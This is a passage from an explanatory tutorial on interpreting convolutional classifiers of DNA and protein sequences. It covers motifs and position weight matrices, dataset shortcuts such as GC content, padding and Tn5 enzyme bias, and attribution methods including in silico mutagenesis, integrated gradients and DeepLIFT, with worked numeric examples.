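# Explaining convolutional classifiers of biological sequences: finding important positions and motifs, and testing whether to trust them

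## What a sequence classifier learns and what there is to explain

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that detects short local patterns in its input and combines them into a prediction. Computer scientists developed the design for images. Since 2015 biologists have also trained such networks on DNA, RNA and protein sequences, often to sort them into classes, such as DNA that binds a given protein and DNA that does not. The trained network outputs a probability but no reasons for it. Explaining the network means working out which letters of a sequence drove a prediction, or which recurring patterns the network learned from its training data. Researchers do this partly to check the model and partly because the patterns may be new biological findings.

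### Transcription factors and the assays that locate them

DNA is a long string of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Its two strands carry the same information because A always pairs with T, and C with G. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and raise or lower the activity of genes. Humans have about 1,600 of them. Each binds to certain short stretches of DNA, called its binding sites, which are usually 6 to 20 letters long according to *Linking hierarchical classification of transcription factors*. A factor's binding sites are similar but not identical, and the pattern they share is called its motif.

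Where a factor binds depends on more than its motif. Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues (2025) list several other influences in *JASPAR 2026*, which describes the latest release of a large motif database. These include how tightly the cell has packed the DNA at that spot, the DNA's physical shape, and which other proteins bind nearby.

Experiments are therefore needed to find the occupied sites. ChIP-seq finds them for one chosen protein. Researchers chemically fix proteins to the DNA, break the DNA into fragments, use an antibody to pull out the fragments carrying the chosen protein, sequence the ends of those fragments, and map them back to the genome (*Practical Guidelines for the Comprehensive Analysis of ChIP-seq Data*). Pile-ups of fragments mark the bound regions. ATAC-seq, which Buenrostro, Giresi and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Transposition of native chromatin for fast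 and sensitive epigenomic profiling*, instead finds regions where the DNA is accessible. An enzyme cuts the DNA, mostly where it is not packed away, and attaches a known tag to the cut ends. The tagged fragments mark the accessible regions. DNase-seq, an older assay, also finds accessible regions but uses a different cutting enzyme.

In each case the label covers a whole region, often hundreds of letters long, while a binding site inside it may be only ten letters long. The labels don't mark where the site is. A network that predicts well has presumably found some useful pattern in the region, but we can't tell from the labels alone what it is.

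### From letters to a probability

Take the eight-letter sequence ATGACTCA. Its last seven letters, TGACTCA, are a binding site of AP-1, a protein complex that helps to keep DNA open in many cell types. A network needs numbers, so the first step is one-hot encoding, a table with one row per position and one column per letter:

| Position | Letter | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
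| 2 | T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | G | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A protein sequence would need twenty columns, one per amino acid; nothing else changes.

The network's first layer consists of filters, small tables of weights that slide along this encoding. Here is one, three positions wide, that responds most strongly to TGA:

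| Filter position | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At each placement, one multiplies every weight by the 0 or 1 beneath it and adds up the products. Because each row of the encoding holds a single 1, this amounts to picking one weight per position. The network then adds a constant, the bias (here −2), and applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Motif Dashboard*, write the operation out for DNA. For a single filter it comes to

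z(t) = max(0, b + Σ W(k, a) · x(t + k − 1, a)),

where x is the encoding, W the filter, b the bias and t the starting position, and the sum runs over filter positions k and letters a.

| Start | Letters | Match score | With bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ATG | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | TGA | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | GAC | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | ACT | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | −5 | 0 |
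| 5 | CTC | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | −5 | 0 |
| 6 | TCA | 2 − 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 | 1 |

Max-pooling then keeps only the largest value in each block of neighbours, which shrinks the table and makes the result less sensitive to small shifts of the pattern. With blocks of three, the six values become 4 and 1. A final layer multiplies each by a weight, say 0.5, adds the results and subtracts 1, which gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 1.5. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts this to a probability of 0.82 that the sequence is bound.

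Replacing the G at position 3 with C lowers the best match from 6 to 3 and the probability from 0.82 to 0.50. Replacing the C at position 5 with T leaves the probability at 0.82. So the network's output depends on the G at position 3 but doesn't change with that swap at position 5. Anybody can see this from the weights when there is only one filter, but nobody can do so by eye for a model as large as Basset (Kelley, Snoek and Rinn, 2016), an accessibility model with 300 filters in its first layer alone. Two more convolutional layers slide over the outputs of the layer before and so pick up the spacing and orientation of patterns, and two fully connected layers combine the results. Training adjusts all the weights together until the probabilities come close to the experimental labels.

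### Motifs, matrices and logos

Long before neural networks, biologists described motifs with position weight matrices (PWMs). To build a PWM, one lines up known binding sites, counts how often each letter occurs at each position, and turns the frequencies into weights, commonly the logarithm of the ratio of a letter's frequency to its background frequency. The AP-1 motif, for example, is usually written TGASTCA, where S stands for C or G. In an idealised matrix, the six fixed letters occur in every site, so against a background frequency of 0.25 each has a weight of log₂(1/0.25) = 2. At the middle position, C and G each occur half the time and have a weight of log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1. The score of a candidate site is the sum of its weights, so a perfect match scores 6 × 2 + 1 = 13. A letter that never occurs at a position would have a weight of minus infinity, so in practice people add a small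 count for every letter at every position.

The sequence logo, which Schneider and Stephens introduced in 1990, shows the same information as a picture. Each position has a stack of letters with a total height of 2 + Σ p log₂ p bits, where p is the frequency of each letter. Each letter takes up a share of the stack equal to its frequency. A position that never varies has a height of 2 bits, and one where all four letters are equally common has a height of zero. The S in AP-1 is a 1-bit stack, half C and half G.

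A first-layer filter has the same shape as a PWM and scores sequences the same way, which is why Kelley and colleagues call the two similar. However, a PWM's weights come from counting sites, whereas a filter's weights are whatever helped the network to predict, and one filter need not hold one whole motif. Basset, for example, spread the 19-letter site of CTCF, a protein that helps to organise the genome, over twelve filters.

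PWMs also have limits that a network can overcome. As Ovek Baydar and colleagues note, the matrices treat each position as independent and leave out the site's surroundings. Kelley and colleagues tested how much the surroundings affect their model, Basset. They took only test sequences with the AP-1 motif near the centre and measured how well Basset separated the accessible ones from the rest, using the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random accessible sequence above a random inaccessible one. A model that had learned only the motif would score 0.5, the same as guessing, but Basset averaged 0.86. Inserting the motif into random sequences showed part of the reason. In one type of fibroblast, the average prediction was 0.49 for the full motif, 0.25 if a T came just before it, and 0.10 if an A also came just after. Runs of A and T further out also lowered the prediction. An explanation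 that reported only the AP-1 motif would miss much of what this model does.

### Where the practice came from, and where it stands

Routhier and Mozziconacci (2022), in *Genomics enters the deep learning era*, count DeepBind, DeepSEA and Basset among the first and most emblematic methods in the field. DeepBind (2015) used a separate network for each protein to score how well a sequence would bind it. DeepSEA (2015) took in 1,000 letters of DNA and predicted 919 labels together, covering protein binding, DNA accessibility and chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA. Basset (2016) predicted accessibility in 164 cell types. The developers of DeepBind and DeepSEA were already probing their models by changing each letter of a sequence in turn and plotting how the output changed.

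In the same year, Lanchantin and colleagues focused on explanations. They trained convolutional networks, recurrent networks (which process a sequence step by step) and a combination of both to recognise binding sites, and found the combination the most accurate. They also built a set of displays for comparing what the networks had learned. One display, the saliency map, uses the gradient of the output to give every letter of one test sequence a number. Another, class optimisation, holds the trained weights fixed and adjusts an artificial input, rather than a test sequence, until the network's score for "bound" stops rising.

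A saliency map is a local explanation: it explains one prediction on one sequence. Class optimisation aims at a global explanation, which describes what the model does across many sequences. The two are easy to confuse but can differ. A letter that matters in one sequence may matter because of a neighbour that other sequences lack, and an average over thousands of sequences can hide a motif that matters only when certain other features are present. In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) treat moving from local scores to recurring patterns as a separate task with its own tools. Most current practice also scores many sequences first and then looks for recurring patterns.

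Models have since grown much larger. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes in a million letters and predicts 5,930 kinds of human measurement. It combines convolutional layers that condense the sequence, transformer layers (the design behind large language models) that relate distant parts of it, and a decoder that restores the fine detail. AlphaGenome matched or beat the best competing model in 25 of 26 tests of predicting what a genetic variant does. Nagai and colleagues describe a change in what models predict, from yes-or-no labels to whole profiles of signal along the genome, which carry more information about, for example, the strength of a motif.

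Purely convolutional networks are still in use. Nagai and colleagues report that in some settings well-tuned ones match transformer-based models, and that comparisons between designs often reflect how much effort went into tuning. The 2026 release of JASPAR includes 1,259 networks of a convolutional type called BPNet, with the motifs that its curators extracted from them for 240 transcription factors. The same explanation methods also apply to the largest models. To explain individual AlphaGenome predictions, Avsec and colleagues changed letters one at a time, drew the results as logos and matched those against JASPAR, much as one would with a small classifier. Classifiers are simpler to explain in one respect, because importance scores need a single number to explain and a classifier already outputs one. With a model that predicts a profile, the user must first reduce the profile to one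 number, and Nagai and colleagues warn that the choice of method can change the scores considerably.

### What the model uses and what the cell uses

Go back to the eight-letter network. A correct account of it would say that swapping C for T at position 5 makes no difference. As a statement about AP-1 that is false, since the motif has C or G there. "What does the model use?" and "What does the cell use?" have separate answers, and an explanation can be right about either and wrong about the other. Suppose a classifier of AP-1 binding has learned from data in which bound regions happened to contain more G and C than unbound ones:

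| | Right about the cell | Wrong about the cell |
|---|---|---|
| **Right about the model** | The scores mark TGACTCA. The model relies on it, and AP-1 binds there. | The scores mark stretches rich in G and C. The model does rely on them, but AP-1 does not recognise them. |
| **Wrong about the model** | The scores mark TGACTCA, where AP-1 does bind, but the model's output came from the G and C content. | The scores mark letters that matter to neither, for instance because the gradient is noisy. |

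In the lower-left case, a researcher who compares the marked letters with known motifs will find a perfect match and miss the error. Catching it requires changing the G and C content while leaving the site alone, then checking whether the model's output changes. An explanation's faithfulness is how well it describes what the model uses, and agreement with known motifs is at best indirect evidence of it. In the upper-right case the explanation is already faithful, so a better method would not help. Nagai and colleagues likewise write that misleading interpretations may come from a model that generalises poorly rather than from the method.

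How much this matters depends on what the network is for. Routhier and Mozziconacci propose treating a trained network as an emulation of the cell's DNA-binding machinery, and using it to run quick experiments and generate hypotheses. That seems fair for hypotheses, but Nagai and colleagues are warier of stronger claims, because models trained on observational data tend to pick up coarse statistical associations, and high accuracy on unseen parts of the genome does not rule that out. For example, in one human cell type, motifs of the FOX family of factors are unusually common in the regions bound by 37 other proteins, so a classifier for any of those proteins could predict better by using the FOX motif.

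It is less clear than the table suggests whether the classifier would then be wrong about the cell. It has found real biology if a FOX protein helps the other protein to bind, but only a correlation if both favour the same open DNA. Base composition is ambiguous in the same way. Kelley and colleagues took its influence on Basset as a sign that a site's context matters to its function, and they note that runs of A and T are known to narrow one groove of the double helix.

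Biology is an unusually good field for testing explanations because many of the answers come from experiments that did not involve neural networks. The main JASPAR collection now holds 2,633 motifs, 1,019 of them from vertebrates, and its curators admit a motif only if independent evidence in the literature supports it. When Kelley and colleagues compared Basset's filters with a similar catalogue, 45% significantly matched a known motif, although the network had trained only on sequences and accessibility labels. No comparable catalogue exists of the pixel patterns that identify a dog in a photograph. Researchers can also use software in the new JASPAR release to plant known motifs at chosen positions in artificial sequences, so they know the correct answer at every position.

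The catalogue is incomplete, however, because motifs are known for only about two thirds of human transcription factors. A pattern without a match may therefore be a discovery or an artefact. Kelley and colleagues found that Basset's unmatched filters included fragments of known motifs, detectors of base composition, and some sharply defined patterns that they could not assign to any protein.

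## Checking the classifier and its data before explaining it

A shortcut is a feature that separates the classes in a particular dataset but isn't what the researcher wanted the model to learn. Training adjusts the weights to lower the error, and relying on a shortcut often lowers it quickly. The imagined AP-1 classifier that relied on G and C content had learned a shortcut. An accurate explanation of that classifier would give positive scores to Gs and Cs all along the sequence and would not highlight the binding site. A researcher can mistake this result for a discovery, because some transcription factors, such as SP1, do recognise stretches rich in G and C.

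The checks have to start with the data and the classifier, because a bad explanation is harder to notice in DNA than in a photograph. Krismer, Hammelman and Gifford (2022), in their paper on *seqgra*, a toolkit for simulating sequence data, point out that anyone can see whether a saliency map highlights the cat or the background, but nobody can check 1,000 letters of DNA that way. Labels are also less accurate in genomics, where a significant fraction of examples are assigned to the wrong class.

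### Base composition

GC content is the share of letters that are G or C. Accessible regions often have a higher GC content than the rest of the genome, partly because many gene promoters do. Krützfeldt, Schubach and Kircher note in *The impact of different negative training data on regulatory sequence predictions* (2020) that laboratory handling may also recover GC-rich DNA better. A classifier can also use letter pairs to tell the classes apart. For example, the pair CG is rare in most of the human genome but not in many promoters, so two sets of sequences can match in GC content and still differ in how often G follows C.

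A classifier that relies on base composition can make uneven errors. In *Negative dataset selection impacts machine learning-based predictors for multiple bacterial species promoters*, the best classifier trained with protein-coding sequences as negatives recognised 77% of promoters and 87% of non-promoters overall. In *Acinetobacter baumannii*, the species with the lowest GC content, the figures were 97% and 75%. The model apparently classified DNA rich in A and T as promoters.

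A more direct test is to shuffle the test sequences of both classes. A simple shuffle keeps the count of each letter, and a stricter one also keeps the count of each neighbouring pair. Both destroy most binding sites, so if the classifier still ranks shuffled positives above shuffled negatives, it is using composition. *CAKR* (2025), which compares genomes by their short words rather than with a convolutional classifier, used both shuffles and also evened out GC content. It interpreted a clear drop in performance after evening out GC content as a sign that GC content had contributed strongly, and little change as a sign that it was not the main driver.

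### Choosing the negatives

A classifier learns the difference between its two classes, so the choice of negatives changes what there is to explain:

| Negative sequences | What still separates them from the positives | What the model tends to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Positives with single letters shuffled | Everything except letter counts | Motifs, but also letter pairs typical of natural DNA |
| Positives shuffled with letter pairs kept | All longer patterns | Motifs, but also signs of artificial DNA |
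| Random stretches of genome | Composition, repeats and motifs | Often GC content |
| Stretches of genome matched for GC content | Motifs, and anything the matching missed | Motifs common to bound or accessible regions |
| Regions accessible in another cell type | Features specific to either cell type | Motifs of cell-type-specific factors |

Krützfeldt and colleagues compared shuffled and genomic negatives, using accessible regions from five human cell lines. They trained convolutional networks and support vector machines, with similar results. Support vector machines trained against letter-pair shuffles had an average AUC of 0.96 when the test negatives were also shuffles, but only 0.64 when they were real genomic sequence. Those trained against GC-matched genomic sequence averaged 0.90 when tested against the same kind of negatives and 0.83 against shuffles. The likely reason is that shuffling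 creates eight-letter words that are rare in real genomes, and the models learned to recognize them. An explanation of such a model would partly describe features of shuffled DNA.

GC matching can be incomplete. Even at its strictest setting, the software Krützfeldt and colleagues used found too few negatives to match the most GC-rich positives, and the models still learned GC content. Yet the models trained with the loosest matching best predicted the measured activity of liver enhancers (stretches of DNA that raise gene activity), because activity in that experiment rose with GC content. Matching can therefore remove a real signal along with the artefact. For finding motifs, strict matching still seems safer, since one can study the effect of GC content separately.

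Models trained with either shuffled or genomic negatives learn little about what distinguishes cell types. A model trained on lung cancer cells with shuffled negatives recognised 90% of the accessible regions in those cells and 84% of those in liver cancer cells. All the models did poorly at telling regions open in only one cell line from regions open only in others, although convolutional networks trained with genomic negatives scored almost seven percentage points higher in AUC than those trained with shuffled ones. To find the motifs that distinguish two cell types, it is better to train on that comparison directly, but the explanation may then miss motifs that both cell types need, such as CTCF's.

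Changing the negative sequences can change the reported motifs even when the positives stay the same. *Interpretable prediction of DNA replication origins in S. cerevisiae* used a transformer to recognise the places where yeast starts copying its DNA. With random negatives, the explanation recovered a close match to the ACS, the motif that these places share. With negatives designed around the ACS, the same procedure found no significant motif in the test set. The paper attributes this to having fewer than 45 sequences and a weaker model. That is plausible, but one would expect the same result if the ACS no longer separated the classes.

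### Length, padding and position

Many networks need inputs of one size, so researchers often pad shorter sequences with rows of zeros. This padding can reveal a sequence's length. The three-letter filter in the earlier example has a bias of −2 and outputs zero on padding. With a bias of +1, it would output 1 wherever it covered only padding, and later layers could add up those values to estimate the real sequence's length. If positives tend to be longer than negatives, the network could predict the class from that estimate alone.

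Three quick tests for bias from sequence length are to classify by length alone, add padding and see whether the prediction changes, and look for high importance scores where the real sequence ends. Krützfeldt and colleagues avoided this bias by cutting a 300-letter window around the centre of every accessible region and choosing negatives of the same length.

But centring also creates a shortcut, because binding sites in the positives now sit near the middle, while similar sequences in the negatives can be anywhere. According to Krismer and colleagues, most network designs learn a class-specific word at the centre of the window almost perfectly from few examples. One test is to move the window by, say, 50 letters, so that the site is still inside, and see whether the prediction falls. High importance scores in the middle are weak evidence of this shortcut by themselves, because the real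 sites are there too. A common remedy is to shift the training windows at random. Cakmakci and Li (2026), in *DNA-aware evaluation and debiasing of sequence-to-function models*, shifted them by up to 500 letters either way when training accessibility models.

Sometimes the fixed position has a biological cause. Promoter datasets align every sequence at the start of its gene, and the well-known TATA motif occurs at a nearly constant distance from that point. Random negatives rarely have a good TATA match at exactly that position. *PromID* (2018) warns that a network will then classify most sequences with TATA there as promoters and learn little else. Its remedy is to train a model, add the non-promoters it misclassifies as promoters to the negatives, and retrain, repeating until few errors remain.

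A single letter can reveal the class of some sequences. *TriTower-m6Am* (Xiong and Jia, 2026) uses a benchmark in which the task is to recognise adenosines in messenger RNA that carry a chemical mark called m6Am, from windows of 41 letters. Every negative has a C just before the central adenosine, by definition, but only 90.1% of the positives do, so any window with another letter there must be a positive. Changing that letter in the test windows would show whether a model has learned to use this difference.

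### Related sequences in the training and test sets

Genomes contain many near-copies, such as duplicated genes and the remains of mobile DNA. If one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, a model can score well by memorising. *Detecting and avoiding homology-based data leakage in genome-trained sequence models* found that the accuracy of models predicting gene activity varied with how similar the test sequences were to the training sequences. It notes that even a completely overfit model can make accurate predictions for relatives of its training sequences. A memorised family could appear in the explanations as one long "motif" that is really the sequence of the repeat.

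Researchers usually hold out whole chromosomes for testing. This keeps overlapping windows from being split between the training and test sets, but Nagai and colleagues point out that similar sequences can lie on different chromosomes. The amount by which such similarity inflates results varies widely. For a classifier of a chemical mark on proteins, *Training PBertKla on an Integrated Multi-Source Dataset with a Machine-Learning Layer* reports an AUC of 0.913 with a random split, 0.906 with similar windows kept in the same set, and 0.897 with whole proteins kept in the same set. In *Pocket-Surface Discrete Differential Geometry as a Leakage-Robust Feature Class*, separating similar proteins cut the correlation between predicted and measured strength of small-molecule binding to proteins from 0.699 to 0.468.

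Similarity between the test and training sequences has to be measured. The software hashFrag does this by aligning them. According to its *Basic usage* page, it can then remove test sequences that have relatives in the training set, group the results by similarity, or build a new split. In the hashFrag tutorial, two sequences count as related if their alignment score is at least 60. The developers chose this cutoff by looking at the scores between shuffled sequences.

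### Enzyme preferences and ChromBPNet

The shortcuts so far come from how people assemble the dataset, but the assay can also introduce one. Tn5, the enzyme in ATAC-seq, cuts some sequences more readily than others. If two positions are equally exposed but Tn5 cuts the first four times as readily, about 80 of every 100 cuts at these positions will be at the first. A network that predicts cuts from DNA will learn which sequences Tn5 cuts more readily, because this does affect where the cuts in the data occur.

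The preprint *ChromBPNet* (Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to separate Tn5's preference from the cell's own regulation. ChromBPNet is a convolutional network that reads 2,114 letters and predicts two things about the central 1,000: the total number of cuts and their profile, which is how they are distributed across positions. The team first trained an uncorrected version on a leukaemia cell line, calculated importance scores in 30,000 accessible regions and grouped the high-scoring stretches into motifs. The scores for the total gave motifs of well-known factors, including CTCF, SP1 and the pair GATA–TAL. The scores for the profile gave several motifs that matched no known factor, and the top ones strongly resembled Tn5's preference. Real motifs were rarer and distorted. DNase-seq, which uses another enzyme, had a milder version of the same problem.

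The correction starts with a small network, the bias model, trained only on background regions with very few cuts. Cakmakci and Li give the limit as the lowest 1% of cut counts in accessible regions. Few factors bind in these background regions, so the enzyme's preference accounts for much of the pattern. If bound sites were included, the bias model would learn real motifs and the correction would then remove them. Pampari and colleagues therefore searched the bias model for motifs of known factors and found none. They also applied it to accessible regions, where it predicted the profiles fairly well but not the totals, for which the correlation was −0.16.

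Next, the bias model's weights are fixed and a larger network trains alongside it. For the profile, the two networks' outputs at each position i, b(i) from the bias model and s(i) from the larger one, combine as

p(i) = e^(b(i) + s(i)) / Σ e^(b(j) + s(j)),

where p(i) is the predicted share of cuts and the sum runs over all positions j. Adding the outputs in the exponent multiplies their effects. In the example above, the bias model already supplies the factor of four, so the larger network gains nothing by learning it again. After training, the user disconnects the bias model and explains only the larger network.

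| Check | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Motifs from profile scores, 30,000 regions in an immune cell line | Tn5 motifs dominate | No Tn5 motifs; motifs of known immune-cell factors |
| GATA1 motif placed in random DNA, same cell line | Apparent binding footprint | No footprint |
| Distance between ATAC-seq and DNase-seq predictions, leukaemia cell line | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Distance between the profile importance scores of those two models | 0.15 | 0.10 |

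The distances are Jensen–Shannon, which are 0 for identical profiles. The measured ATAC-seq and DNase-seq profiles were 0.81 apart. The GATA1 result is especially convincing because the right answer is known. That cell line doesn't make GATA factors, so nothing should bind there. The better agreement between the assays also suggests that much of what remains in the profiles comes from the cell, since the two enzymes have different preferences.

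The correction depends on the quality of the bias model. When Pampari and colleagues trained one on naked DNA, stripped of its proteins, the corrected motifs were contaminated with Gs and Cs. Nagai and colleagues describe Tn5 bias as partly correctable. Users should therefore check each new model. *Epigenomic landscape of single vascular cells reflects developmental origin* did this by placing Tn5's preferred sequences in random DNA and retraining any model whose highest predicted value at a single position exceeded 0.002.

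A simple classifier of accessible and inaccessible regions is probably less affected by Tn5 bias, because its label is closer to a region's total count than to the profile of counts along the region. Pampari and colleagues found no Tn5 motifs in the importance scores for the total count.

### What to have before going on

Before computing importance scores, one should test the classifier on held-out chromosomes and use a separate validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Using the test set for those decisions would make the test results too optimistic. Cakmakci and Li, for example, tested on chromosomes 1, 3 and 6, validated on 8 and 20, and trained on the others.

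One also needs a simple baseline trained and tested on the same sequences, such as GC content alone or letter-pair frequencies, which are slightly harder to beat. If GC content reaches an AUC of 0.80 and the network 0.82, the network may have learned little about motifs. A classifier with a high AUC can also produce many false positives when negatives are far more common than positives. Over whole chromosomes, the uncorrected ATAC-seq model of Pampari and colleagues had an AUC of 0.98 but an average precision of 0.42. Averaged over the possible cutoffs, fewer than half of the regions it selected were accessible.

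Finally, checking the classifier requires training several models from different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Krützfeldt and colleagues trained each network ten times and found that the runs differed considerably in how well they predicted enhancer activity. All the runs are worth keeping, because importance scores can differ even between equally accurate models.

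## Scoring the importance of each position

An importance score can measure a letter's sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the letter changed, or its contribution, which is how much of the output is due to the letter. Nagai and colleagues note that the common methods differ in which of these they estimate, and the results can be very different. Suppose a sequence has two copies of a motif and the model needs only one to be confident. Changing either copy alone makes no difference, so each has zero sensitivity, although together they account for the whole prediction. Sensitivity is therefore useful for judging whether a mutation would matter, but contribution is usually better for finding motifs, because a map of sensitivity could miss both copies.

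### Changing one letter at a time

In silico mutagenesis (ISM) measures sensitivity directly. It replaces the letter at position i with another letter a and records

Δ(i, a) = f(x with a at position i) − f(x),

where x is the original sequence and f is the model's output. Each position of a DNA sequence has three possible replacements, so a sequence of L letters needs 3L extra predictions. A protein sequence needs 19L.

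DeepSEA takes 1,000-letter inputs, so ISM needs 3,000 predictions per sequence, which is slow over tens of thousands of sequences. But each prediction covers all 919 of DeepSEA's labels, so a single run of ISM explains all of them.

### Gradients

A gradient estimates the same changes without making them. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced saliency maps for images in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). For a sequence, the map consists of the derivatives

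S(i, a) = ∂f / ∂x(i, a),

which are the rates at which the output rises as the entry for letter a at position i rises. Software finds all of them together in one backward pass, which starts at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the input. As tangermeme's *Tutorial A3*, part of the manual of a toolkit for analysing sequence models, points out, the cost of ISM grows with the length of the input, while the cost of gradients grows with the number of outputs. Explaining all of DeepSEA's labels would take 919 backward passes.

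In the eight-letter network described earlier, the filter matched TGA at positions 2 to 4 and, more weakly, TCA at positions 6 to 8. The output to explain is the logit of 1.5 (the number that goes into the sigmoid). Position 3 lies under the filter's middle row, whose weights for A, C, G and T are −1, −1, 2 and −1. The final layer multiplies by 0.5, so the gradients at position 3 are −0.5, −0.5, 1 and −0.5.

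Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the matching entry of the one-hot encoding. Since those entries are 0 or 1, this keeps only the gradient of the letter that is present, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) notes. Here are the results for the whole sequence, next to those of ISM:

| Position | Letter | Gradient times input | Change in logit when another letter replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
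| 1 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | T | 1 | −1.5 |
| 3 | G | 1 | −1.5 |
| 4 | A | 1 | −1.5 |
| 5 | C | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | T | 1 | −0.5 |
| 7 | C | −0.5 | +1.5 for G, 0 for A or T |
| 8 | A | 1 | −0.5 |

The Ts at positions 2 and 6 have the same gradient, but replacing the one at position 2 lowers the output three times as much. For a change from T to A at position 6, the gradients predict a fall of 1.5. The actual fall is only 0.5, because the ReLU's output drops from 1 to 0 and can't go any lower. Gradients are exact only for changes much smaller than swapping a letter. ISM also shows that a G at position 7 would create a second TGA, which we can't see from the score for the C that is there.

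The gradient-times-input scores add up to 4.5, but the logit is 1.5. The difference of −3 comes from the biases, which belong to no letter. Biases can also make these scores jump. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a ReLU with a bias of −10. When its input rises from just below 10 to just above it, the output stays close to zero, but the input's score jumps from 0 to about 10.

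Gradients can also be noisy because, as Nagai and colleagues point out, training rewards accurate predictions and does nothing to make the output change smoothly between similar sequences. A model can therefore predict held-out data well and still have erratic gradients. The SmoothGrad method averages the gradients over many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added.

### When one copy of a motif is enough

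Let a and b represent two copies of a motif, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent, and let the output be min(1, a + b). Shrikumar and colleagues build this network with a single ReLU, as 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b). One copy is enough to bring the output to its maximum of 1, so the output is saturated when both are present.

The gradient for each copy is then 0, since a small change to either a or b leaves a + b above 1, and so gradient times input is also 0. Deleting either copy alone leaves the output at 1, so single deletions score both copies 0. Only deleting the two together shows that they matter. Shrikumar and colleagues treat this as a failure of these methods. That seems right if the aim is to find which parts of the sequence support the prediction, but 0 is the correct score if the aim is to find whether losing one copy would change the prediction.

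ISM on real sequences can also miss important letters within a single motif if the model's output stays at its maximum after one mismatch. A low ISM score for a letter is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

### Integrated gradients

Methods that measure contribution need something to measure it from. They compare the input with a reference, such as a sequence without the motif, and divide the difference in output among the positions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients for this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method moves in a straight line from the reference r to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

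IG(i, a) = (x(i, a) − r(i, a)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r)) / ∂x(i, a) dα.

In the saturated example, let the reference be a = b = 0. At a point α along the line, both copies have the value α and the output is min(1, 2α). The gradient for a is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. Each copy scores 0.5, and together they account for the change in output from 0 to 1. Completeness is the property that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs.

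Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a limited number of points, each of which requires a backward pass. It usually counts the gradient at the corner, 0.5, as 0, so with five evenly spaced points at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, only the first two have a gradient of 1. Each copy then scores 0.4, and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With ten evenly spaced points, the total is exactly 1. Real networks have many more such corners. In *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020) chose 250 points after testing how stable the scores were for a model of RNA splicing, the cutting and joining of RNA.

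A straight line between two sequences also passes through inputs that don't exist, such as a position that is 60% A and 40% G. The network never trained on such mixtures, and Jha and colleagues list this as a possible source of artefacts. They tried curved paths that stay closer to the data.

### DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP

DeepLIFT, developed by Shrikumar and colleagues, needs only one backward pass per reference. It runs the network on the input sequence and the reference and records how much each unit's value differs. It then divides the difference in output among the inputs, so that their contributions add up to that difference.

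To do this, it replaces the derivatives of the ordinary backward pass with multipliers. A multiplier is the contribution of a unit's change divided by that change. Multipliers combine by a chain rule just as derivatives do. For a linear step, the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU with input u and output h, the simplest option, called the Rescale rule, is

m = (h − h₀) / (u − u₀),

where u₀ and h₀ are the values for the reference.

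In the saturated example, the ReLU's input is u = 1 − a − b. It falls from 1 for the reference to −1 when both copies are present, and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is −1 / −2 = 0.5, although the gradient at that point is 0. Copy a enters the ReLU with a weight of −1, and the ReLU enters the output with a weight of −1, so copy a's contribution is 1 × (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Copy b's contribution is also 0.5.

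These agree with the Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. To compute them, one switches the inputs from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each input causes. Here, whichever copy is switched first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5. Real sequences have too many orders to try, and Shrikumar and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation. DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT by averaging the scores over several references. The two are so closely related that people often write DeepLIFT/SHAP.

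The approximation can fail when a prediction depends on two motifs at once. For example, if the output is min(a, b), with a = 3, b = 2 and a reference of zero for both, the Rescale rule and integrated gradients both give all the credit to b, the weaker motif. Shrikumar and colleagues propose a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats the positive and negative changes entering each ReLU separately. In this example, it splits the credit equally, giving each motif a score of 1.

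| Method | Work for one output | min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1: scores of a and b | min(a, b) with a = 3, b = 2: scores of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 backward pass | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 backward pass | 0 and 0 | 0 and 2 |
| Deleting one at a time, as in ISM | 3L predictions for L letters | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 backward pass per point on the line, per reference | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 2 |
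| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1 backward pass per reference | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 2 |
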